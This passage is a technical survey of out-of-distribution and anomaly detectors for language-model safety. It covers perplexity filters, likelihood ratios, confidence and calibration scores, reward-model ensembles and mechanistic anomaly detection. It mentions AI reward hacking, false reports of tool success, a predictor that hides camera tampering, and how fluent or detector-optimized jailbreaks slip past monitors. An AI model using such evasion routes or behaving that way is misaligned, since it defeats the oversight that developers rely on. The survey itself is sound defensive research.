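Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a surprisal of 2 nats. Its perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4. In one altered version, 10 tokens become very surprising, at 8 nats each. In another, 100 tokens become moderately surprising, at 4 nats each.

| Conversation | Mean, in nats | Perplexity | Highest single token | Highest 10-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
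| Unchanged | 2.0 | 7.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 tokens at 8 nats | 2.3 | 10.0 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 tokens at 4 nats | 3.0 | 20.1 | 4 | 4 |

The last column is the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, assuming that the surprising tokens are next to each other.

Suppose the means of normal conversations follow a Gaussian distribution centered at 2 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate would be about 2.7 nats. The conversation with 100 changed tokens easily exceeds this threshold, but the one with 10 very strange tokens does not, and about one in six normal conversations scores higher than it does. Feng and colleagues observed this dilution in their data. Perplexity worked better on flattery, which affects many tokens, than on lies about tool calls, which affect few.

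Scoring each conversation by its highest single-token surprisal would reverse the ranking, but this maximum tends to rise with length even in normal text, which contains isolated surprises such as an unusual name. If one normal token in 1,000 has a surprisal above 8 nats, and these tokens occur independently, at least one appears in about 18% of normal 200-token conversations and 86% of normal 2,000-token conversations. A threshold on the maximum would therefore have to depend on length.

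Averaging over a sliding window of ten tokens is a compromise that reduces the effect of one odd name, but it works only if the strange tokens are close together. If the 10 tokens at 8 nats were spread evenly through the conversation, no window would contain more than one of them, and the highest window average would be only 2.6 nats.

### When unfamiliar data look more likely

A model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to new data of the kind it was trained on, so low likelihood is not a reliable sign of unfamiliar data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, then measured how many bits per dimension it needed to encode other images. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images needed 3.464 bits per dimension,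 while photographs of house numbers, which the model had never seen, needed only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

The same reversal occurred with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of image model. But the reversal did not occur in both directions, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than images of house numbers.

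Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the difference for a simplified version of Glow by the average and variance of the pixels in each collection. If a collection varies less than the training data and lies near its centre, the model can give it higher likelihoods than the training data. Toxic texts got low distance scores in Saghir's tests for much the same reason. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes more of the problem to the models' architecture and to how well training had optimized them, because the problem was less severe in two more flexible types of model.

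Language models have a version of this problem too. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* reports an AUROC of 0.008 for the raw likelihood of a Llama 2 model, with 20 Newsgroups forum posts as the reference data and sentences from film reviews as the new data. The detector got almost every comparison backwards, mainly because the forum posts are much longer and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. Perplexity avoids most of this length effect by averaging over tokens, but other properties unrelated to meaning can still lower it, such as the repetition that caused errors in Arora and colleagues' density detector.

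### Typical is not the same as probable

The most probable outcome can also be a very strange one. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads. Yet almost every real sequence has about 600 heads, because there are vastly more such sequences, even though each is far less probable than all heads. The mean negative log-likelihood is 0.51 nats per flip for all heads and 0.67 for a sequence with 600 heads.

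Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this observation into a test. Normal data should have a negative log-likelihood close to its expected value *H*, called the entropy, which they estimate by the average over the training data. The test flags a batch of *M* inputs if its average is too far from *H* in either direction:

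| (1/*M*) Σ<sub>m</sub> −log p(*x*<sub>m</sub>) − *H* | > ε

They set ε by drawing many batches of normal data the model had not seen and recording how far each batch's average fell from *H*.

When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches containing two house-number images and all batches containing ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of normal batches. The test failed when the likelihoods of normal and unfamiliar images overlapped. One model trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters nearly the same likelihoods as clothing, so the test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images in each.

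A two-sided test applied to text would catch the repetitive sentences that an ordinary perplexity threshold misses. It would probably also flag harmless boilerplate, such as a standard legal notice that a model can predict almost word for word. Because the test relies on batches, it is better suited to detecting drift in a service's traffic than to warning about one conversation.

The theory behind the test is also less settled for real data than for coin flips. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the typical set is hard to define beyond simple cases, such as data whose components are independent. Li and colleagues write that different definitions of typicality can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

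### Likelihood ratios

Li and colleagues object to likelihood scores on more basic grounds. A detector should estimate the probability that an input is OOD, and by Bayes' rule this depends on two distributions:

p(OOD | *x*) / p(ID | *x*) ∝ p(*x* | OOD) / p(*x* | ID)

A likelihood score uses only the denominator on the right. In their example, the ID data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and the OOD data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. The ratio ranks inputs by their value, from lowest to highest, and reaches 0.92, because a value of −2 is rare in the ID data but much rarer in the OOD data.

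No other score has higher recall than this ratio at the same false positive rate, a result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But nobody knows p(*x* | OOD), so a developer needs a stand-in for it. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that many existing methods amount to different choices of stand-in, and that the ratio is a principled method rather than a fix for a flawed one. Using the raw likelihood amounts to assuming that all possible OOD inputs are equally probable, which for text would mean that OOD inputs are random strings of characters.

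The stand-in in Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is a model of the background. They wanted to detect DNA from newly discovered bacteria, and noticed that the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on how many of its bases were G or C. This proportion varies widely among bacteria and says little about whether a sequence is new. They assumed that each input has a background part *x*<sub>B</sub> and a meaningful part *x*<sub>S</sub>, generated independently:

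p(*x*) = p(*x*<sub>B</sub>) p(*x*<sub>S</sub>)

They then trained a second model on copies of the reference data in which they had replaced some characters at random, typically 10–20%. This destroys meaningful patterns but keeps overall statistics, so the second model, p<sub>0</sub>, should predict the background about as well as the first. The background terms then cancel:

*S*(*x*) = log p<sub>0</sub>(*x*) − log p(*x*) ≈ log p<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>S</sub>) − log p(*x*<sub>S</sub>)

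The AUROC for new bacteria rose from 0.626 to 0.755. The ratio also corrected the reversals in images, raising the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. In the clothing pictures, the likelihood had mostly tracked the number of black background pixels. Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate using other OOD data, which a developer facing an unforeseen failure may not have, but they found that simulated OOD data could also work.

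### A base model and its fine-tuned version

Many developers already have a better stand-in for text: the base model from which they made their fine-tuned one. Andi Zhang and colleagues tested this in the paper with the near-zero AUROC above. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, or one that ranks texts in the same order:

*S*(*x*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> [ log p<sub>base</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub><t</sub>) − log p<sub>tuned</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub><t</sub>) ]

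For example, a base model and a version fine-tuned on legal documents might both give "the" a probability of 0.2 at some point in a text, so the word adds nothing to the score. "Appellant" might have a probability of 0.001 under the base model and 0.02 under the tuned one, which lowers the score by 3.0 nats. If "simmer" falls from 0.002 to 0.0004 after tuning, it raises the score by 1.6 nats. The score depends on how fine-tuning changed each token's probability, so a rare word is not suspicious merely because it is rare.

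The table gives AUROCs for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, without any examples of the texts to detect.

| Reference data | Texts to detect | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Forum posts | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | Requests of two other types | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | Requests outside the known intents | 0.821 | 0.917 |
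| Normal emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Normal text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio performed best in every comparison except the one with text messages. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this violates the method's assumption that OOD text is ordinary human language. A misspelled word is improbable under both models, so taking the ratio cancels much of the evidence that the text is unusual. The same could happen with jailbreak prompts that contain strings of gibberish, even though raw perplexity catches these prompts easily.

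CLINC150, which has narrow intents, remains the hardest near-OOD test. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached 0.982 on it, but used the labels of all 150 intents.

The ratio can also be unreliable when computed on a short question. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect general questions put to models specialized in mathematics or law. For a law model and questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.246 when computed on the question alone and 0.908 when computed on the model's answer. The models often gave visibly odd answers to unfamiliar questions. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a mathematics model calculated a percentage of states and answered 30.

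The best part of the exchange to score differed between models. Computing the ratio for the answer given the question worked even better for the mathematics model, with AUROCs of 0.739 to 0.988 on three sets of questions, but gave only 0.005 to 0.392 for the law model. A developer who chose this version based on the mathematics results would have had a detector that ranked the law model's examples in the wrong order more often than not.

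A base model represents human writing in general, most of which is harmless. If the tuned model was trained on safe conversations, the ratio would therefore be as likely to give a high score to a harmless exchange on a new subject as to a harmful one. A better comparison model would represent text that resembles actual failures. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on spam, the AUROC for text messages rose to 1.000, but this requires examples of what the detector should find.

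### Perplexity and the quality of the output

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether perplexity can detect distribution shift and whether it can predict bad output, which a warning needs to do. They fine-tuned one model to summarize BBC news articles and trained another to translate English into French. They then measured the perplexity each model assigned to its own output, given the input.

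Perplexity detected shift fairly well when the summarizer received dialogues or Reddit stories, with AUROCs of 0.800 to 0.909. On news from CNN and the Daily Mail, its AUROC was 0.424, which means that summaries of these unfamiliar articles looked slightly more normal than summaries of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was to output "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that a model can produce with high confidence. In translation, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.343 to 0.657 across nine test sets. A relative Mahalanobis distance on the output's embeddings had an AUROC of at least 0.958 on all the summarization sets.

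Human raters scored the quality of 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. Ren and colleagues compared these ratings with perplexity using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For BBC articles, τ was 0.256, which means that perplexity agreed with the raters on about 63% of pairs, ignoring ties. For one set of dialogues, the kind of input for which a warning matters most, τ fell to 0.068, or about 53% of pairs, which is close to guessing.

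The distance score had the opposite weakness. It barely correlated with quality among the BBC summaries (τ of 0.053) but did better than perplexity when all four datasets were mixed (0.385 against 0.300). Adding the percentile ranks of the two scores gave a τ of 0.415 on the mixture. In translation, where quality was measured automatically, the same kind of sum raised τ from 0.286 to 0.361. Ren and colleagues interpret perplexity as a measure of ambiguity in the task and distance as a measure of missing training data, so each supplies information the other lacks.

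In translation, no score reliably flagged legal texts as out-of-distribution, but the model translated them better than any of the other new texts, so flagging them would have been a mistake. The experiments measured quality, not safety, and the same combination may not help with alignment failures.

### Filters for jailbreak prompts

Developers began to consider perplexity as a defence in 2023, after researchers showed that a computer search could find strings of characters, usually gibberish in appearance, that make a model answer a harmful request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested one filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt and another that measures it in windows of ten tokens. Across five models, the two filters caught at least 99% of the prompts containing such strings.

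Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in AdvBench, so all of those requests passed and the filter detected only the gibberish, not the harmful intent. It also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions when it scored the whole prompt and 9% when it scored windows of text. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that blocks prompts outright, but thought it could still be useful for sending suspicious prompts to other defences. The search methods of the time struggled to find attack strings that were both fluent and effective.

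Later evaluations confirm that the filter works well only on unreadable text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* evaluates it against instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email. The filter worked extremely well when the instructions were unreadable and poorly when they were readable. According to the report, it can also raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity.

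*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although some of the attempts had succeeded. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) likewise found that a sliding-window filter barely reduced the success of fluent attacks on an older open model. This agrees with the measurements of Addepalli and colleagues, whose natural-sounding harmful questions contained no especially improbable stretch of words.

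Even the false positive rate is hard to control. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their filter to block 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions, but the rate was different on other collections of harmless prompts. A threshold chosen on everyday questions may flag far more than 1% of a programmer's prompts, so a developer has to check the threshold on each kind of prompt the model receives.

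## Detectors that use the model's own confidence

Distance and likelihood detectors compare an input with a reference set. Confidence detectors instead use the probabilities that a network assigns to its own possible outputs. They assume that the network is less certain when an input is unlike its training data. They add almost no computation because the network already calculates these probabilities, and they need reference data only to set a threshold.

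### From logits to an OOD score

The last layer of a classifier gives each label *k* a number *z*<sub>k</sub>, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>)

The simplest detector uses the model's largest output probability, called the maximum softmax probability. Others use the entropy of the probabilities, the largest logit, or the energy, which combines all the logits.

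Suppose a guard model labels prompts safe or unsafe. It gives a prompt in an unfamiliar format logits of 4 for safe and 0 for unsafe, so its confidence is 0.98. It gives a familiar kind of question about household chemicals, close to the border between the labels, logits of 5.2 and 5.0, so its confidence is 0.55. In the table, a higher score marks a prompt as more unusual.

| Score | Formula | Unfamiliar prompt | Familiar borderline prompt |
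|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 − max p<sub>k</sub> | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Entropy | −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub> | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Maximum logit | −max *z*<sub>k</sub> | −4.00 | −5.20 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>) | −4.02 | −5.80 |

The first two scores flag the familiar prompt. The other two rank the unfamiliar prompt as more unusual because its logits are smaller overall. Softmax discards the logits' overall level. For example, adding 10 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10.

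The usual training loss also depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly require familiar inputs to have large logits, and energy works as a detector only if they happen to have them.

### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the source

Li and colleagues argue that all four scores measure uncertainty about which known label is right, when a detector should measure uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low.

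A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks, so its confidence could not separate dogs from trucks. Confidence can also be low on familiar images. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, so more than one label is right and the classifier is uncertain. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from those of new kinds of object with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

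Li and colleagues also tested 14 image networks on three OOD collections, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Softmax confidence missed 66.5% of OOD images on average, and the other three scores each missed more than 60%. Energy's advantage in the guard-model example therefore does not hold in general.

The scores did no better on text. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model fine-tuned on the sentence pairs of MNLI, where its accuracy was 96.3%. At the same kind of threshold, the four scores missed 95–96% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, about as many as a random score would miss. They missed 83–88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. The captions pose the same task as MNLI in a different style, so BART's confidence may have been justified there. The Wikipedia pairs come from a different task, so those misses are stronger evidence against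 the scores.

Uncertainty about the label can still help with safety. A guard model that gives "safe" and "unsafe" nearly equal probability may well be wrong, even if the prompt is familiar. Checking confidence misses the errors a model makes with high confidence, but in Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's tests, plain confidence found a classifier's errors better than more elaborate detectors did.

Training a network to be uncertain about unusual inputs can also make it less accurate. Li and colleagues tried outlier exposure, which penalizes confident predictions on a chosen set of OOD examples. Detection improved for most new kinds of image, but accuracy on familiar objects in altered styles fell by more than 10%. A safety-trained model trained this way could similarly become less reliable at refusing a familiar harmful request in a new language.

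Training with an explicit "other" label did not generalize well either. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognized bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

### Ensembles and reward models

An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. If they disagree about an input, the training data did not settle the answer. The entropy of their average prediction has two parts:

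entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

If one guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, their average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, of which 0.64 comes from disagreement between the models. If both had given 0.5, the total entropy would be the same, but none of it would come from disagreement. An ensemble can therefore distinguish a question whose answer training did not determine from one that every member rates as borderline.

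Li and colleagues object that this is still uncertainty about labels. With unlimited ID data, the members would stop disagreeing, although OOD inputs would still exist. In an experiment with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a method that estimates this kind of uncertainty became worse at OOD detection as the training set grew.

Alignment researchers have tried using ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning. As training changes the language model, its responses move away from the ones the reward model learned human preferences from. The language model can then get high rewards for responses that people would not like, which is called reward hacking or overoptimization. Disagreement among the ensemble's reward models might reveal that the responses have shifted.

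Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways to combine the rewards *R*<sub>i</sub> of five models:

*R*<sub>worst</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> *R*<sub>i</sub>

*R*<sub>weighted</sub> = mean(*R*<sub>i</sub>) − λ variance(*R*<sub>i</sub>)

If four models give a response a reward of 3 and the fifth gives −2, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. With λ = 0.5, the weighted reward is 0, and the worst-case reward is −2. A response that gets 1.5 from all five models has a lower mean but scores higher under both cautious rules.

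These experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judges. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the initial model to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

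Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned five reward models from each of five pretraining runs. The models were nearly equally accurate on familiar data, but when picking the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose models shared a pretraining run, and both beat single models.

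All members of an ensemble could still make the same mistake. When the language model was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. When it was trained to summarize, its summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. This is a serious weakness in a shift detector, because that is where it is most needed. The ensemble of guard models that Feng and colleagues tested on MOOD could fail in the same way.

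Later work has refined the method without removing this problem. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and both cautious rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

*R*<sub>β</sub> = −β log mean( exp(−*R*<sub>i</sub>/β) )

A very large β gives the mean, a very small one gives the minimum, and the first two terms of the formula's expansion give the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Other researchers have reduced the computation ensembles need, for example by giving one shared network several output layers, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes, but sharing components makes the members more alike. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a negative result for selection by disagreement. It cites a similar result from Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that their ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly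 related to its errors, partly because all members came from the same language model.

### Measuring uncertainty in generated text

A language model acts as a classifier at every step, with the tokens in its vocabulary as the labels. The average entropy over a response of *T* tokens, where *v* runs over the vocabulary, is:

*H*(*y* | *x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> p(*v* | *x*, *y*<sub><t</sub>) log p(*v* | *x*, *y*<sub><t</sub>)

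Perplexity depends only on the tokens the model wrote, while this entropy also depends on the alternatives. Both can be high because there are many ways to word the same answer. Semantic entropy is meant to avoid this. The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris have a semantic entropy of zero. If seven name Paris and three name Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats.

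A user or developer can also ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found large differences between models on questions with four options. Claude Opus 4.6 gave probabilities across the whole range, and they were clearly higher for correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always gave either about 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, or 80–100%. With so few values in between, a developer could not finely adjust the false alarm rate.

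### Calibration after alignment training

A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts *N* answers into bins *B*<sub>m</sub> by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (|*B*<sub>m</sub>| / *N*) × | accuracy(*B*<sub>m</sub>) − confidence(*B*<sub>m</sub>) |

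Pretrained models are often fairly well calibrated, but alignment training tends to make them overconfident. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put about 22,000 factual questions to five open models before and after this training. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Errors with a confidence of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common after training. The number of answers with this level of confidence also rose, so the table includes the share of those answers that were wrong, calculated from the published counts.

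| Model | Confident errors, before → after | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The chat format explains only part of the change. When Huang and colleagues gave three aligned models the same bare prompts as the base models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before alignment training.

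Sampling more answers did not help much, because 68% of the confident errors stayed the same across ten samples. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for aligned ones. The middle layers gave no early warning either, because confidence built up only in roughly the last 15% of layers for both right and wrong answers.

Part of the cause may be what developers reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. Another cause, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers.

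Some of the damage is reversible. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training could widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses, which cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) partly restored calibration by blending a pretrained model's weights with those of its aligned version.

### Hallucination detection as OOD detection

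In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two OOD scores from image classifiers to find hallucinations, which they define as incorrect answers. They reason that a language model can produce an answer it has no basis for, much as a classifier shown a new kind of object must still choose one of its known labels.

Let *h* be the features from which the model computes its logits, *w*<sub>v</sub> the output weights for token *v*, and *c* the token with the largest logit. For models such as Llama 3.2, whose output layer adds no constants to the logits, the two scores simplify to:

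NCI = *z*<sub>c</sub> / ‖*h*‖

fDBD = average over other tokens *v* of ( *z*<sub>c</sub> − *z*<sub>v</sub> ) / ( ‖*w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>v</sub>‖ ‖*h*‖ )

NCI is the largest logit relative to the length of the feature vector. fDBD measures how far the features would have to move before a different token had the largest logit. Liu and colleagues average each score over all the tokens in a response, and a low average suggests a wrong answer.

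The original image detectors subtract the mean of the training features from *h*. That mean is impractical to compute for a language model, so Liu and colleagues instead subtract the point where all tokens have logits as nearly equal as possible, which is zero for Llama 3.2. This gave an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.628 for a mean estimated from one task's training questions. The resulting detector uses no reference data. It measures how decisively the model chose its tokens, not how far the input lies from the training distribution.

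The table gives AUROCs for separating wrong from right answers to commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems. Semantic entropy used three samples per question.

| Score | Llama 3.2 3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen 2.5 7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Asking the model | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.680 | 0.703 | 0.729 |
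| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |

On the larger Qwen 3 32B, fDBD reached 0.657, 0.806 and 0.654 on the same three tasks, compared with 0.584, 0.769 and 0.539 for perplexity. The advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. These gains are useful, but fDBD's scores for right and wrong answers still overlap a lot.

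Hallucinations and alignment failures can both look fluent, and both may become more common when a prompt falls outside what training covered. Some responses are both, such as a false report that a tool call succeeded. But a response can break a standard of behaviour without any factual error. For example, a model that is accurate about chemistry may write correct bomb-making instructions with high confidence. A detector of factual uncertainty would then be more likely to flag faulty instructions than accurate, dangerous ones.

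### Does confidence predict unsafe compliance?

For a safety-trained model, the closest equivalent to a safe/unsafe classifier's confidence is the probability of refusing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates it by adding up the probabilities of a set *R* of stock refusals, such as "I cannot":

P<sub>refuse</sub>(*x*) = Σ<sub>*y* ∈ *R*</sub> p(*y* | *x*)

A value near 0.5 is a reasonable warning, because the model might comply on one attempt and refuse on the next. A value near zero is ambiguous, because it is correct for a request for a cake recipe but also results from a successful jailbreak.

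Models are usually more confident when they refuse than when they give harmful responses. *Safety Instincts* (2025) measured average token entropy over 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four aligned models and found it 0.37 to 0.68 higher in harmful responses than in refusals. But refusals tend to use stock phrases, which are easy to predict. A monitor needs to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, which also vary in wording, so entropy may be less useful for that task.

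In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared a model's confidence on jailbreak and harmless prompts, measured by the probability of the most likely first token of its response. They expected lower confidence on jailbreaks, because jailbreaks create conflicts between the model's training aims or fall outside its safety training. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens.

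Chen and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt, which raised confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. They also divided the logits by a temperature before applying softmax, which can change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, an input with logits of 10, 9 and 1 has a top probability of 0.73, lower than the 0.79 for an input with logits of 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 2, the first input has the higher top probability, 0.62 compared with 0.58.

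The table shows AUROCs for three of the paper's six models. AutoDAN is an automated search for fluent jailbreak prompts, and the cipher attack encodes the request. The plain score already includes the temperature adjustment.

| Model | AutoDAN, plain | AutoDAN, with added sentence | Cipher, plain | Cipher, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 | 0.921 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
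| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 | 0.303 | 0.888 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.472 | 0.822 |

Vicuna was almost always more confident on AutoDAN prompts than on harmless ones. AutoDAN searches for prompts that make a harmful response as probable as possible, so when the search succeeds, the model can comply confidently. The added sentence corrected the reversal, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its effect varies between models and versions. They also chose the temperature using training data that included attacks. When an attacker optimized against the detector on a smaller Vicuna model, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.476.

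Confidence was clearly better than perplexity at detecting the cipher prompts. These prompts follow a fixed format with worked examples, which made them easier to predict than ordinary prompts, so perplexity ranked almost all of them as more normal, with AUROCs below 0.03. But the harmless prompts in these tests came from different datasets, and the main tests measured how well the score identified attacks, not whether the model then gave a harmful answer.

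In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) compared models' stated confidence with what they did. Gondil showed four models 300 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, plus two paraphrases of each. The models predicted whether they would refuse and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil then gave them each request in a new conversation.

| Model | Correct predictions | ECE | Correct at top confidence | Share of predictions at top confidence |
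|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 76.3% | 79.1% |

These figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 80% of the time when it was less than fully confident, so sending those cases to a human reviewer would make sense. The same calculation gives about 94% for Llama, which means it was right more often when it was less than fully confident than when it was fully confident. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at top confidence. Alignment training does not ruin every kind of calibration, but a developer has to test each model separately.

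Predictions were least accurate, at 56% to 79%, for requests that a model refused only some of the time. Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models rarely face truly ambiguous cases. But with three versions of each request, the possible rates are normally 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so the result is weak evidence of how sharp the boundary is.

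The errors most relevant to safety are those in which a model predicts that it will refuse and then complies. They made up 60 of Claude Sonnet 4's 63 errors, and its error rate was highest, at 20.7%, on requests that Gondil had rated "likely harmful". A system could raise an alarm whenever a model makes this kind of error. Gondil recorded whether the models refused, but not whether their answers were harmful, so the share of these alarms that would be correct is unknown. The requests were also worded plainly, and a jailbreak might change the prediction as well as the response.

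## Detectors that look for an unusual internal process

A model can give an ordinary answer to an ordinary question, with high confidence, even when it reached that answer through an unusual internal process. A detector that scores only the text or the model's confidence may miss this. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual computation behind the response.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In the main example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts what they will show. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will leave a fake or tamper with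 the cameras. The predicted pictures look the same, so no one can tell from the output which reason applies.

Christiano suggests collecting cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault, then using the model's weights to explain why it predicts in those cases that the diamond is safe. For each new case, the developer tests whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, the system raises an alarm, and nobody needs to foresee how a theft would work.

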